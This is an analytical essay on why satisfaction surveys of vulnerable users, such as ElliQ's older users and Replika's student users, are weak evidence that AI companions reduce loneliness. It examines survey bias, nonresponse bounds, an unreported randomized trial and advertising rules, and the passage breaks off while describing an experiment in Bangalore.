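# Why satisfaction surveys from vulnerable users are weak evidence that AI companions help

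## What satisfaction surveys measure and what counts as benefit

An AI companion is a chatbot or robot that people use for ongoing social and emotional company. Some are built for this purpose, including Character.AI and Replika, which are chatbots that take on a persona, and ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older people who live alone. People also find company in general assistants such as ChatGPT, which their makers sell mainly for practical tasks. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) define an AI companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. That seems the right definition for studying what happens to users.

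Makers of AI companions, and public agencies that pay for them, often support them with satisfaction surveys, which ask users whether they like the product or think it helped them. Many of those users are vulnerable, meaning that age, isolation, disability, illness or dependence makes them more likely to be harmed or makes it harder for them to answer candidly. High approval from these users is weak evidence that the companion helps, because approval would probably be high even if it didn't. The users could still be right, and the companion could be helping them a great deal.

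### Who uses AI companions

Estimates of use vary widely, mostly because researchers define it differently. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. One in ten used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. Three months later, a survey at Elon University classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". But the definition in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) includes anyone who had used a chatbot to amuse themselves, and 66% of the group had done that. Only 20% of the group had turned to one when lonely, which is about 5% of adult internet users and close to Pew's 4% for companionship.

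Age matters too, and in a direction that may surprise people who picture a pensioner with a robot. According to the Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 7% of adults under 30 use chatbots for companionship, against 1% of those aged 65 and over. Older people often meet companions by another route, through public programs. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), in *Building a companion*, describe how New York State piloted ElliQ in 2022 and Washington State from 2024. In 2026 Washington began paying for the robot through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. (Two of the paper's authors work for ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, one of them as its chief executive.)

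Among children, use is higher in several vulnerable groups. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 for the country's online safety regulator. It counted only products marketed as companions, and found that 8% of the children had tried one. This included 12% of children with a disability, 7% of those without, and 17% of those with a diagnosed mental health condition. In Britain, 16% of the vulnerable children in Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025) said they used chatbots because they wanted a friend. In autumn 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 12% of US teenagers overall had used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

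If people in difficulty are more likely to start using an AI companion, then users and non-users differed beforehand, and comparing how the two groups are doing now will mix the companion's effect with the effect of whatever led people to use it.

### Four things that pass for benefit

When someone says that an AI companion "helps", they may mean that users like it, that users believe it did them good, that their scores on a validated scale improved, or that their lives improved. People easily confuse these meanings, so they may cite a survey showing that users like a companion as evidence that it improved their lives.

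Enjoyment of chatbots is a poor indicator of whether users think chatbots help them. Gottfried and colleagues asked the same 2,605 chatbot users about both. Of these, 36% enjoyed using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, but only 16% thought chatbots helped their happiness, and 74% thought they made no difference to it. So at least a fifth of all the users enjoyed chatbots without thinking chatbots made them happier. Slightly more users said chatbots harmed their relationships with other people (15%) than said they helped (13%). Most of these people use chatbots for searching and for work, so the figures don't show whether companions help.

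Use is also a poor measure of enjoyment. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which summarizes a US survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, reports that 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time, but only 11% of the teenage users enjoyed it "a lot". One explanation the institute offers is that young people treat AI as a tool and so don't expect to love it.

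A validated scale is a questionnaire that researchers have tested for consistency and checked against other signs of what it is meant to measure. The standard scale for loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. In its 20-item version, people rate how often they have experiences such as lacking companionship or feeling left out, from "never" to "often". Each answer scores from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80, and a higher total means a lonelier person. The items are about the respondent's life and don't mention any product.

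Benefit can also mean changes in a person's life, such as more visits from family, better sleep or fewer evenings in distress. Researchers call these changes, along with a real fall in loneliness, welfare outcomes because they affect how well a person's life goes. A product can please its users without improving their welfare, or even while damaging it. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to give up smoking. That person may rate the service highly.

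ElliQ's makers commit themselves, in a code of ethics that Berlinger and colleagues reprint, to AI that strengthens relationships between people and does not replace them. Users' approval cannot show whether ElliQ does this, because a user could be delighted with the robot while her sister calls less often. Testing that would require counting phone calls and visits, or at least asking about them.

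### From a change to a published figure

Suppose a 79-year-old widow has had a companion robot for six months and answers the survey question "Has it made you feel less lonely?" Error can enter at each of the several steps between what happened to her and the percentage in a press release.

A user has to notice that she has become less lonely before she can report it. She must remember how lonely she was six months ago and compare that with how she feels now, which is hard for anyone and harder with a failing memory. Brief improvements in mood may also be easier to notice than a slow trend, or the lack of one. In the Elon survey, 77% of companion users said they "often" or "sometimes" felt better after interacting with AI. Someone could truthfully give that answer every week for months without becoming less lonely.

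Next she has to turn what she noticed into an answer. Some people tend to agree with whatever a questioner says, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. She may want to please the agency worker who brought the robot, or worry that someone will take it away if she complains. Answers can also err in the opposite direction. Herbert and colleagues warn that children may underreport their use of companions because they are embarrassed or want to hide it from a parent. The worry is realistic, since the researchers recruited the children through their parents, and only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it.

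People who dislike a product tend to stop using it, so a survey of current users misses them. Suppose 100 people try a companion and 40 give up within six months because it did nothing for them. If 54 of the remaining 60 say it helped, the company can report 90% approval, though only 54% of the people who tried the product would have given that answer. Non-response bias, which occurs when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't, can also inflate approval. If contented users fill in the form and indifferent ones ignore it, approval rises even though the product helps people no more than before.

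Finally, whoever publishes a survey chooses which figures to report. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reports a poll of 496 US adults on how chatbots had affected their sense of loneliness. About 10% said it was better, 5% worse and 45% unchanged, while 40% had never used a chatbot. Among those who had used one, 17% felt less lonely and 75% felt no different. A marketing department could also accurately say that twice as many people reported an improvement as reported a decline. In the Australian survey, 85% of the children who had used AI assistants or companions said these had at some stage made them feel something positive, and 47% said they had made them feel something negative, so a publisher could similarly choose which figure to report.

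Elon's 77% comes from a question about how people feel after a conversation, while Verasight's 17% comes from a question about their loneliness overall. The polls also covered different people, so the gap has more than one cause. But the 77% shouldn't be cited as evidence on loneliness, because Elon's question didn't measure it.

### What would have happened anyway

Even if every step went well, and the widow is less lonely and says so, the robot may not have helped her. That depends on what would have happened to her without it. Knox and colleagues define a companion as harmful if people end up worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Benefit should be judged by the same comparisons, and an agency deciding how to spend its money might also compare the robot with an alternative, such as a weekly call from a volunteer.

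Nobody can observe how a particular person would have fared without an AI companion. People look for help when things are at their worst, after a death, a move or a hospital stay, and many would have recovered somewhat on their own. Questionnaire scores also contain noise, so a group picked for its high distress scores will include people who were having an unusually bad day. Both effects move later scores back toward the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

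Suppose the average score in a population is 40 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a program enrolls people who average 60, and scores taken six months apart correlate at 0.7. If the population's average and spread stay the same, regression to the mean gives the group an expected score at follow-up of 40 + 0.7 × (60 − 40), or 54. That is a six-point drop in loneliness without any help. If each member had received a robot on the first day, many would accurately report that they had been in a bad way, that the robot came, and that they now feel better, even if the robot had no effect.

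Some users might also have got worse without the companion. An 88-year-old man with a progressive illness and a shrinking circle of friends might well have become lonelier over the year. If his loneliness score stays flat, the companion may have helped him, and both the score and his own sense that "nothing has changed" would understate the benefit. Comparing people with their earlier selves can therefore understate or overstate the benefit, though overstatement seems more likely in programs that recruit people in a crisis.

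### How far an answer should move a belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. In an invented example, 90% of users whom a companion helps agree that it helped them, and 75% of those it doesn't help also agree, for the reasons above. A user's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.75, or 1.2.

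Suppose that before hearing from her, an official thought there was a 30% chance that the companion helps. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.2 gives odds of 0.51, or a probability of about 34%, so her answer raises the official's estimate by four percentage points. For the official to reach even odds, the ratio would have to be 2.3, which means that no more than about 39% of the users of a useless companion could agree that it helped.

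Disagreement would be stronger evidence than agreement. On the same figures, 10% of users disagree when the companion helps and 25% when it doesn't, a ratio of 0.4. A single "no" would therefore lower the official's estimated probability that the companion helps from 30% to 15%. Poor ratings deserve attention when users had strong reasons to be polite.

Many survey answers that are each weak evidence can together be strong evidence, if they are independent and we know how often users would praise a helpful companion and a useless one. If those rates were exactly 90% and 75%, a survey in which 90 of 100 users agreed would favor the hypothesis that the companion helps by more than a thousand to one. But in practice nobody knows how many users would praise a useless companion, because the rate shifts with the wording, who is asking and who has already quit, and those influences affect all the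 respondents at once. If the rate could plausibly be anywhere between 60% and 95%, 90% approval is unsurprising whether or not the companion helps. Surveying ten thousand more users would measure approval of this companion more precisely, but it wouldn't show how many would praise a useless one.

### The case for asking users

The best defense of self-report is that loneliness is a feeling, so a count of visits can't show that people are wrong about how lonely they are. A woman whose family visits every day may be desperately lonely, and a man who sees nobody for weeks may be content. Researchers who refused to ask people how they feel would measure isolation rather than loneliness, and they would discount people whom others already discount too often.

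This argument is a sound reason to ask people how they feel, with questions like "How lonely are you?", but "Did this make you less lonely?" is a question about cause. To answer it well, a person must recall how she felt before, assess how she feels now, and estimate how she would feel if she had never used the companion. She has special authority on her present feelings and some on her earlier ones, but she can only guess, like anyone else, how she would have felt without it.

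A user's guess about whether a companion helps is sometimes a good one. If a man feels calmer within minutes whenever he talks to his companion, and not on evenings when he doesn't, he has run a rough experiment on himself and his opinion is useful evidence. Asking users directly can also pick up changes that a loneliness score misses. A person who has grown used to company may judge her old loneliness more harshly than she did at the time. Her score may then barely change even though she is sure, perhaps rightly, that she is better off. But these judgments are weaker evidence the slower the change is and the more else is going on in someone's life.

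Researchers can instead ask "How lonely are you?" before and after people use a companion, then calculate the change themselves. This removes some errors. If a person always understates her loneliness by five points, the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The method doesn't correct for regression to the mean, and a user who wants to please can still shade the second answer. Its main advantage is that people who never had the companion can answer the same question. They can't meaningfully answer "Did this make you less lonely?", but their scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale over the same six months can show how much of the change would have happened anyway. A randomized controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the companion, can therefore rely on self-reports and still provide evidence about cause.

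## Surveys run by companies and their partners

In August 2023 the New York State Office for the Aging announced that ElliQ, a companion robot the office had been giving to isolated older people since 2022, had produced a "95% reduction in loneliness". The claim is based on a survey of 107 users, and journalists were still repeating it in 2026.

### How 107 answers became a 95% fall

The 95 percent figure came from 107 people who had had the robot for at least 30 days, according to Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, so it represents about 102 people. A local newspaper article from the week of the announcement, The Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of ‘empathetic’ robots in care of elderly*, instead based the figure on the 800 people in the pilot program, but the state had not yet placed that many robots. Fry (2023),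 in *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years*, reported in late September that a little over 300 people had received one, out of a planned 834.

The 95% figure also meant different things in different accounts. Greg Olsen, the office's acting director, told Fry that 95% of users reported a reduction in loneliness. That same month, WAMC (2023), a public radio station, reported that he said the program had led to a 95% reduction in loneliness. In The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024), 95% of users describe the robots as "helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being".

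Fry's version gives the share of users who became less lonely, while WAMC's gives how much their loneliness fell. Suppose 100 users start at 60 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, where the lowest possible score is 20. If their loneliness fell by 95%, the average user would lose 38 of the 40 points above the minimum and finish at 22, among the least lonely people in the country. If instead 95 of them improved by one point each and the other five stayed the same, 95% of users would be less lonely, but the average would drop only from 60 to about 59. The Star's version could be true with even less improvement, because someone can find a robot helpful on a bad evening and still be as lonely as ever over the year.

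To show a 95% fall in loneliness, the office would have had to measure it before the robot arrived. In the survey that Broadbent and colleagues describe, which included some of the same New Yorkers, users answered questions only after they had lived with the robot for at least 30 days.

The most likely explanation is that someone carelessly shortened "95% report a reduction" to "a 95% reduction", and the press office may not have noticed the difference. But nobody seems to have corrected it. Broadbent and colleagues themselves write of "a 95% reduction in loneliness" in the passage that gives the base of 107. ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, asked what the 95% reduction meant in a 2024 post addressed to New Yorkers, *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers*. It answered that people used the robot more than 30 times a day and that 75% of these interactions were related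 to well-being. Those figures describe how much people use ElliQ, so they can't explain a claim about loneliness.

In February 2026, Small (2026) wrote in *'She Makes Me Laugh'*, an article in Entrepreneur magazine, that ElliQ was "reducing loneliness by 95%". A month later Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reported "a roughly 95% reduction in loneliness" among New York's participants. Both repeated the strongest version of the claim, two and a half years after about 102 people gave a favorable answer. By then New York was funding the program from its regular budget, at about $700,000 a year according to The Star.

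### The company's survey in an academic journal

Broadbent and colleagues give the fullest account of what ElliQ's users think. Their paper covers people who received the robot through 15 programs in the United States and Canada, run by organizations such as New York's aging office, family medicine clinics and Meals on Wheels. Users got the robot for free and were not paid for having it. Elizabeth Broadbent, the lead author, is a health psychologist at the University of Auckland, but her co-authors include staff of ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, among them its chief executive, Dor Skuler. Broadbent told Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*, that the company had primarily run the study.

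The survey went to 278 users, and 173 of them (62%) answered. They had been registered with ElliQ for more than nine months on average. Of those who answered, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely in the robot's company, and 74% rated their quality of life as better or very much better since they got it. Including those who chose "somewhat better" brings the second figure to 90%. Fewer, 56%, agreed that the robot helped them connect with other people.

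The loneliness question covers only the time people spend with the product, as does the Elon survey's question about feeling better after talking to AI. The quality-of-life question covers change over time, but it relies on people's memory of life before the robot. People without a robot couldn't answer either the loneliness or the quality-of-life question.

The authors chose these questions from the CoBot-I-7, a seven-item scale that asks about the effects of a companion robot. They considered other questionnaires too complex for the users. That concern is reasonable for people in their eighties with several illnesses, many of whom will tire quickly. It is a weaker reason for leaving out the UCLA scale altogether, because researchers in Toronto and San Francisco had already planned to use all 20 of its items in a trial of ElliQ with people aged 70 and over.

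The ElliQ robot also presented the survey. The company had found in earlier testing that many people came to see the robot as a friend, so many respondents were in effect telling a friend whether they enjoyed its company. Experiments have found that people can be polite to machines. A survey could avoid this politeness toward the robot by having a stranger telephone respondents instead.

Intuition Robotics had already published figures from what appears to be the same survey, with the same 278 people approached and the same 173 answers. In the company blog post *The Results Are In*, Andruszkiewicz (2023) wrote that ElliQ "reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents", whereas the paper's figure is 80%. The higher figure may include people who agreed only somewhat, since including the mildest positive answer raises the quality-of-life result from 74% to 90%, but the post doesn't explain how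 the company calculated it. The post also presents respondents' opinions about feeling less lonely with the robot as an effect of the robot.

Andruszkiewicz described the respondents as coming from "a randomized group of users", and Demaitre later wrote that the study had "randomized controls". Choosing users at random for a survey helps make them representative of other users, but it doesn't make the survey a randomized controlled trial. The paper has no comparison group, and it calls for randomized trials to find out whether ElliQ works. Broadbent told Demaitre that the next step was a trial in which half the participants would get ElliQ and half would get something else.

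One strength of the survey is that its respondents used the robot at home for months, whereas many studies of social robots observe people in a laboratory for an hour. When ElliQ first went on sale, IEEE Spectrum warned that people often lose interest in social robots after a month or two, once the novelty wears off. Novelty probably can't explain the answers of people who had been registered for nine months. But surveying people who have kept a robot that long means hearing mostly from those who like it.

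### What the missing answers could change

Of the 278 users approached, 105 didn't answer. When economists know nothing about missing answers, they can calculate the result under the most and the least favorable assumptions.

Eighty percent of 173 is about 138 people. The share for the whole group would be 138 out of 278 (50%) if none of the other 105 felt less lonely with the robot, and 243 out of 278 (87%) if all of them did. The same calculation works for the other two questions.

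| Statement | Share of the 173 who answered | Share of all 278 if none of the 105 would agree | Share of all 278 if all of the 105 would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt less lonely when the robot was with them | 80% | 50% | 87% |
| Quality of life better or very much better | 74% | 46% | 84% |
| Robot helped them connect with other people | 56% | 35% | 73% |

The usual margin of error for a survey of 173 people would be about six percentage points either side of 80%, but that covers only chance variation in who was sampled. The uncertainty from the missing answers is about three times as wide, and surveying more people at the same response rate wouldn't reduce it.

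Neither extreme is likely. Broadbent and colleagues found that respondents had used the robot on more days than non-respondents, although the paper describes engagement as fairly good in both groups. People who use a robot less probably think less of it, so the true share of users who felt less lonely was probably below 80%. If half of the 105 non-respondents would have agreed, the share would be 69%. A majority of these users very probably did feel less lonely with ElliQ, which is a reason not to dismiss the survey altogether.

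These results cover only people who had used the robot for at least 30 days, and the paper doesn't report how many gave up sooner. In an invented example, 72 people return the robot early for every 278 who reach 30 days, and none of the 72 feel less lonely with it. The possible range for everyone who received a robot would then be 39% to 69%, which no longer includes the published 80%.

*Interaction with ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Companion Robot among Older People* (Kang, Kim and Pelish, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who had received the robot from a local aging office. Two of them had returned it, partly because they worried about their privacy. The group as a whole found ElliQ helpful for loneliness but not for physical health. Nine people are too few to estimate how often users return the robot, and these nine had agreed to let the office pass on their contact details. But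 the researchers talked to people who had stopped using the robot and learned why, which a survey delivered by the robot would probably have missed.

An earlier company survey shows how strongly selection can affect results. Intuition Robotics' *2022 ElliQ Impact Report* (2022) covers 40 users who chose to take part, online or by phone, after living with the ElliQ robot for 221 days on average. None disagreed that the robot made them feel more companionship and less alone. A group of volunteers who still had the robot could easily contain no critics even if a third of all recipients had been disappointed, whereas the same result from a random sample of everyone who ever received an ElliQ would suggest that no more than about 7% disagreed.

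The company says it used the UCLA Loneliness Scale in that survey, but the results it reports are opinions about what ElliQ did, which the scale doesn't measure. It gives no loneliness scores from before or after people used ElliQ, yet it concludes that a companion robot can be an effective solution for loneliness.

### The trial that has no posted results

Researchers have already run the kind of study that Broadbent and colleagues call for. In 2019 Baycrest, a care center for older people in Toronto, registered a randomized trial of ElliQ (NCT03972787). According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, which reproduces the register entry, the center planned to recruit 100 people aged 70 or over who lived alone, half through Baycrest and half through a partner in San Francisco. It would randomly assign them either to get the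 robot immediately, for eight weeks, or to wait eight weeks for it.

The main measure was the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which participants would complete at the start, in week 9 and in week 18. By week 9, only the first group would have lived with ElliQ, so the waiting group's scores would show how much loneliness changes over two months without it. By week 18, the first group would have been without ElliQ for about two months, so their scores could show whether any benefit had lasted.

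Participants in the trial knew which group they were in, and those still waiting for a promised robot might have rated their lives more negatively as a result. The trial was also small, ending with 54 participants. If loneliness scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, a simple comparison of two groups of 27 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the robot lowered loneliness by about 7.6 points. Adjusting for starting scores would let the trial detect somewhat smaller effects. It could still easily have missed a modest benefit, though it is very unlikely to have missed a fall in loneliness close to 95%.

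Another copy of the entry, kept by Syfrah (2019), dates the last visit for the main measure to January 2020 and the end of the study to July 2020. The researchers last updated it in February 2021. It contains no results, and all 17 of the publications it lists are background reading. *Effect of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, a page from the trial's funder, CABHI, describes the plan but gives no findings. Broadbent and colleagues didn't mention the trial when they wrote three years after the entry's last update, although ElliQ's chief executive was a co-author.

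The record doesn't show why the trial has no results. The outcome may have been disappointing, but research teams also leave studies unpublished because they recruited too few people, staff moved on or a pandemic took up their time. The missing results are therefore not evidence that ElliQ fails. But the public evidence on ElliQ consists mainly of surveys without comparison groups, and the outcome of the one registered comparison remains unknown.

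### Replika and suicidal thoughts

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), the best-known survey of Replika users, covered 1,006 students. They were lonelier than typical students but felt they had plenty of social support, and many used the chatbot as both a friend and a therapist. Three percent, about 30 people, reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts, which is a more serious claim than any in ElliQ's marketing.

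University researchers, not the company, ran this study. Maples, Cerit and colleagues later added in *Author Correction* (2024) that a seed grant from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI had paid for it. But independent funding doesn't prevent selection bias. According to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?*, the researchers emailed people from a list of app users and accepted only those who had used Replika for at least a month. The results therefore could not include students who tried it in a crisis, found it useless or upsetting and deleted it within a week, or anyone who had died.

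404 Media's main complaint is that the study omits reports of harm. Replika users had said for years that the chatbot caused mental health crises, to the point of sharing suicide prevention resources with one another. Critics writing on The Luddite, a technology blog, accuse the researchers of not telling readers that many people use Replika for romance or sex. They argue that this changes what the findings mean, because people who choose such a product may differ from other lonely students. The researchers published a reply, which the critics say avoids their main point. The critics' charge that the researchers "lied by omission" seems too harsh without evidence of intent, but the omission matters to anyone who wants to apply the results to, say, a university counseling service.

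These 30 reports still deserve more weight than satisfaction ratings, because the students answered open questions in their own words and described a specific event. Someone who was close to suicide, talked to a chatbot and then felt the danger pass knows a good deal about what happened. Such accounts are a good reason to study whether chatbots can help people through a crisis.

The students' reports can't show how often Replika helps someone through a suicidal crisis. Suicidal thoughts often come in waves and subside within hours, so some of these students would have come through without Replika, and others might have called a friend. The survey also gives no way to compare the 3% with the share of users Replika made worse, because those users are the most likely to have left. For illustration, if the app had helped as many of the people who ever tried it through a crisis as it pushed into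 one, a survey of those who stayed would still find far more people who were helped than harmed.

Later researchers have nonetheless treated the figure as a sign of what chatbots can do. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, cites the 3% when discussing how chatbots perform in the real world. It suggests that chatbots may work by easing loneliness and helping people manage their emotions. That may be true, but the survey can't establish that Replika prevented suicidal thoughts, so it can't support an explanation of how Replika would do so.

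### Whether it matters who runs the study

There is good evidence for somewhat discounting results that a company has paid for. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence. The papers compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. So if 50 in every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would.

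The sponsored studies in this review did no worse than the others on the usual checks. They assigned people to groups about as well and were better at blinding. The bias must therefore enter somewhere else, perhaps when a company chooses a weak treatment to compare its product with, or decides which results to publish. The sponsored studies' conclusions were also less likely to agree with their results. However, part of the difference may well arise because companies pay for trials only when they already have good reason to expect success.

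Researchers' beliefs can bias results, as money can. In research on psychotherapy, "allegiance" means a researcher's belief in one of the therapies under study, often because they developed it. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 earlier meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.26 between researchers' allegiance and their results. This is a moderate association, accounting for about 7% of the variation in results. It could arise because believers deliver their favorite therapy better, or because they came to believe in it after seeing it work. The opinions of the researchers who conducted the meta-analyses also seemed to matter, since the correlation depended on whether they believed in allegiance bias.

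New York's Office for the Aging doesn't profit from ElliQ, but it does have an allegiance to the robot. It chose ElliQ, spent public money on it and announced the program before anyone had results, so its staff have good reason to hope that it works. A survey from a public agency can look independent of the manufacturer even when both partners want the same answer.

Similar evidence exists about people who evaluate programs they designed. Petrosino and Soydan (2005), in *The impact of program developers as evaluators on criminal recidivism*, examined 300 randomized trials of programs meant to stop people reoffending. The effects were consistently and substantially larger when the evaluators had played a big part in designing or running the program. Developers are just as closely involved in digital mental health research. Alison Darcy, who founded the company behind the therapy chatbot Woebot,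 co-wrote the 2017 paper on its first randomized trial, which the 2026 review still cites for its good results on depression. That trial did have a comparison group, so readers can examine how the researchers reached their result instead of having to trust them.

These studies mostly concern trials, whose design limits how much a researcher's hopes can affect the results. A survey without a comparison group leaves much more to the person running it, who chooses the questions, when to ask them and what counts as agreement. These choices can change the results considerably, even when everyone acts in good faith. Two accounts of Intuition Robotics' surveys, apparently based on the same answers, gave the share of users who felt less lonely as 80% and 95.9%.

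### Why company studies may be all there is

Companies can fairly reply that this research is hard to do without them. Broadbent told Demaitre that academics can't afford to buy large numbers of robots and give them away. Even Paro, a robotic seal that she considers relatively cheap, costs $3,000 to $5,000. Companies also hold the records of who uses their products and for how long, which outsiders can't study without their help. If researchers had refused to work with Intuition Robotics, there would probably be no study of its 173 users. Broadbent and colleagues also disclosed facts that weakened their case, including the difference in use between people who answered the survey and people who didn't. Readers can calculate the bounds above only because the paper reports how many people were approached.

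This is a good argument for publishing company surveys and for academics helping to run them, but it doesn't make the results stronger evidence. The surveys may be worth having until better measures are available. They shouldn't be used to decide whether AI companions help vulnerable users, because satisfaction scores can be high either way.

The argument from cost is also weaker when a government is buying the robots anyway. By September 2023, New York had placed a little over 300 of its planned 834. Since the rollout was going to take time, the office could have drawn lots to decide which eligible people got a robot first. It could have given everyone the UCLA Loneliness Scale at the start and six months later, before the second group received its robots. This would have required a few hundred extra phone calls, some staff time and a statistician. No one would have lost a robot, and some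 people had to wait anyway.

A randomized rollout would have had problems too. Staff might have felt uneasy drawing lots between an applicant who had just lost her husband and one who was merely bored, though the office could have served urgent cases first and drawn lots among the rest. Some people would have dropped out or declined the second call. But even an imperfect rollout would have compared people who had the robot with similar people who didn't, which a survey of users can't do, however honest it is.

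### What US rules require behind a health claim

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising and requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. For health claims, the FTC asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Under its *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2022), which covers health apps, this generally means randomized, controlled trials in people. The guidance describes how the FTC judges whether an advertiser has broken the law, though it isn't itself law.

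The commission's rules on endorsements require a company that advertises a customer's praise to have the same proof it would need if it made the claim itself, and consumer endorsements don't count as that proof. Even a sincere customer can credit a product with an improvement that came from a placebo effect.

An advertisement's implied claims matter as much as its literal ones. A company could accurately report that 80% of 173 surveyed users felt less lonely when ElliQ was with them. But if ordinary readers would take this to mean that ElliQ reduces loneliness, the company would need evidence for that claim too. "A 95% reduction in loneliness" is harder to defend, because most people would think it meant loneliness fell by that amount, which a survey taken only after the robot arrived can't measure.

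ElliQ is advertised as improving health as well as providing company. Intuition Robotics might say that it sells company, much as a television does, and it is debatable whether feeling less lonely is a health benefit, since loneliness isn't a disease. But Andruszkiewicz wrote that ElliQ improved general wellness for 97.6% of respondents, and the state's report, according to The Altamont Enterprise, listed fewer emergency-room visits and better sleep among its self-reported outcomes.

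The commission has acted against a digital product on similar grounds. In 2016 the maker of the Lumosity brain-training games agreed to pay $2 million to settle charges that it had deceived customers by claiming the games could protect them from memory loss and other decline. The commission said the company didn't have the science to support this. It also objected that the company hadn't disclosed that some of the testimonials on its website came from contests with prizes.

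Enforcement on that scale is rare compared with the number of claims. For *Using science to sell apps*, Larsen, Huckvale and colleagues (2019) read the app-store descriptions of 73 leading mental health apps. They found that 64% claimed to be effective, for instance at improving symptoms or mood, but only one app cited published research.

The Food and Drug Administration, the other obvious regulator, reviews medical devices, which are meant to diagnose or treat a condition. Broadbent and colleagues describe ElliQ as a consumer device that does neither, so its maker can sell it without first showing that it works. The FTC's rules apply to sellers' marketing and weren't written for a state agency's press release about its own program. An agency that wants trial evidence for a robot must ask for it before buying.

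## Experiments on agreeing and pleasing the questioner

Surveys of users can't show how many people would praise an AI companion that did nothing for them. Experimenters can get closer to an estimate by asking people to judge something whose merits the experimenter already knows, such as one of two identical phones, and counting the answers that are wrongly favorable. Only one of the experiments below involved a chatbot, and none involved a product people had used for months, so their rates don't apply directly to ElliQ or Replika. But they give some idea of how large the errors can be and which ones a careful survey can remove.

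### Four reasons to say yes

Suppose the robot has made no difference to the 79-year-old widow's loneliness. If an agency worker asks whether it has made her less lonely, she may still say yes out of acquiescence, the habit of agreeing. Researchers detect acquiescence by asking the question again later with the opposite meaning. If she agrees both that the robot made her less lonely and that it left her as lonely as ever, her answers are weak evidence of its effect.

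She may also want to look good, which psychologists call social desirability. It affects people's answers about anything they find embarrassing, and many find loneliness embarrassing. A woman who wants to seem to be coping will understate her loneliness whether or not she has a robot. Researchers can test for this by having some people answer in private and others face to face.

Demand characteristics are cues that tell participants which answer the researcher hopes for. The psychologist Martin Orne defined them in 1959 to include rumors about the experiment, its instructions and the experimenter's manner, as Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues recount in *Yours is Better!* (2012). A company logo on the questionnaire would be such a cue. Participants often want the study to succeed and lean toward the answer they think it needs, though a few resentful participants do the opposite. Researchers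 measure the effect by changing the cue while keeping the product the same.

The widow may also praise the robot out of gratitude, since it was free, the worker carried it up the stairs, and it would be unkind to call it useless. According to research that Dell and colleagues cite, government workers in Indonesia struggled to collect useful satisfaction data in health centers because patients held back their criticism. A state aging office has much the same problem when it surveys the people it gave robots to. Researchers can detect this courtesy by changing who asks the questions, because it is directed at a person.

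A check for one of these errors can miss the others. A grateful user says yes to "The robot helped me" and no to "The robot was a waste of time", so her answers look consistent. Suppose 30 of 100 users answer this way out of politeness, while the other 70 answer frankly and are evenly divided. Then 65 praise the robot, 35 criticize it and nobody contradicts themselves. A researcher who relied on reversed questions would find no bias, although only half of the frank users approve.

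### Two identical phones in Bangalore

Dell and colleagues ran 450 interviews in Bangalore in 2011, each lasting two or three minutes. In their first experiment, 200 men watched the same 21-second music video on two identical smartphones. The interviewer told them that the same video would play on both, but one phone used her new video player. She then asked for their honest opinion on whether one looked better or both looked the same. Both phones actually ran the same player.

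Only 56 of the 200 correctly said that the videos looked the same. Another 103 preferred the interviewer's video and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1.

That ratio can be converted into a percentage of answers by assuming that equal numbers would have picked each phone if the interviewer hadn't claimed one as hers. Her phone got 62 more votes than the other. If her remark only moved people from the other phone to hers, it changed 31 answers, and if it only moved people who would otherwise have seen no difference, it changed 62. So a single sentence changed roughly 16% to 31% of the answers.

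Half of the men were students at an elite scientific institute and half drove auto-rickshaws, which are three-wheeled taxis. Two female graduate students interviewed them. One was a white foreigner who had been in the city for about a month, and the other was an Indian who had grown up in the neighborhood. Most drivers spoke little English, so the foreign interviewer had her colleague translate.

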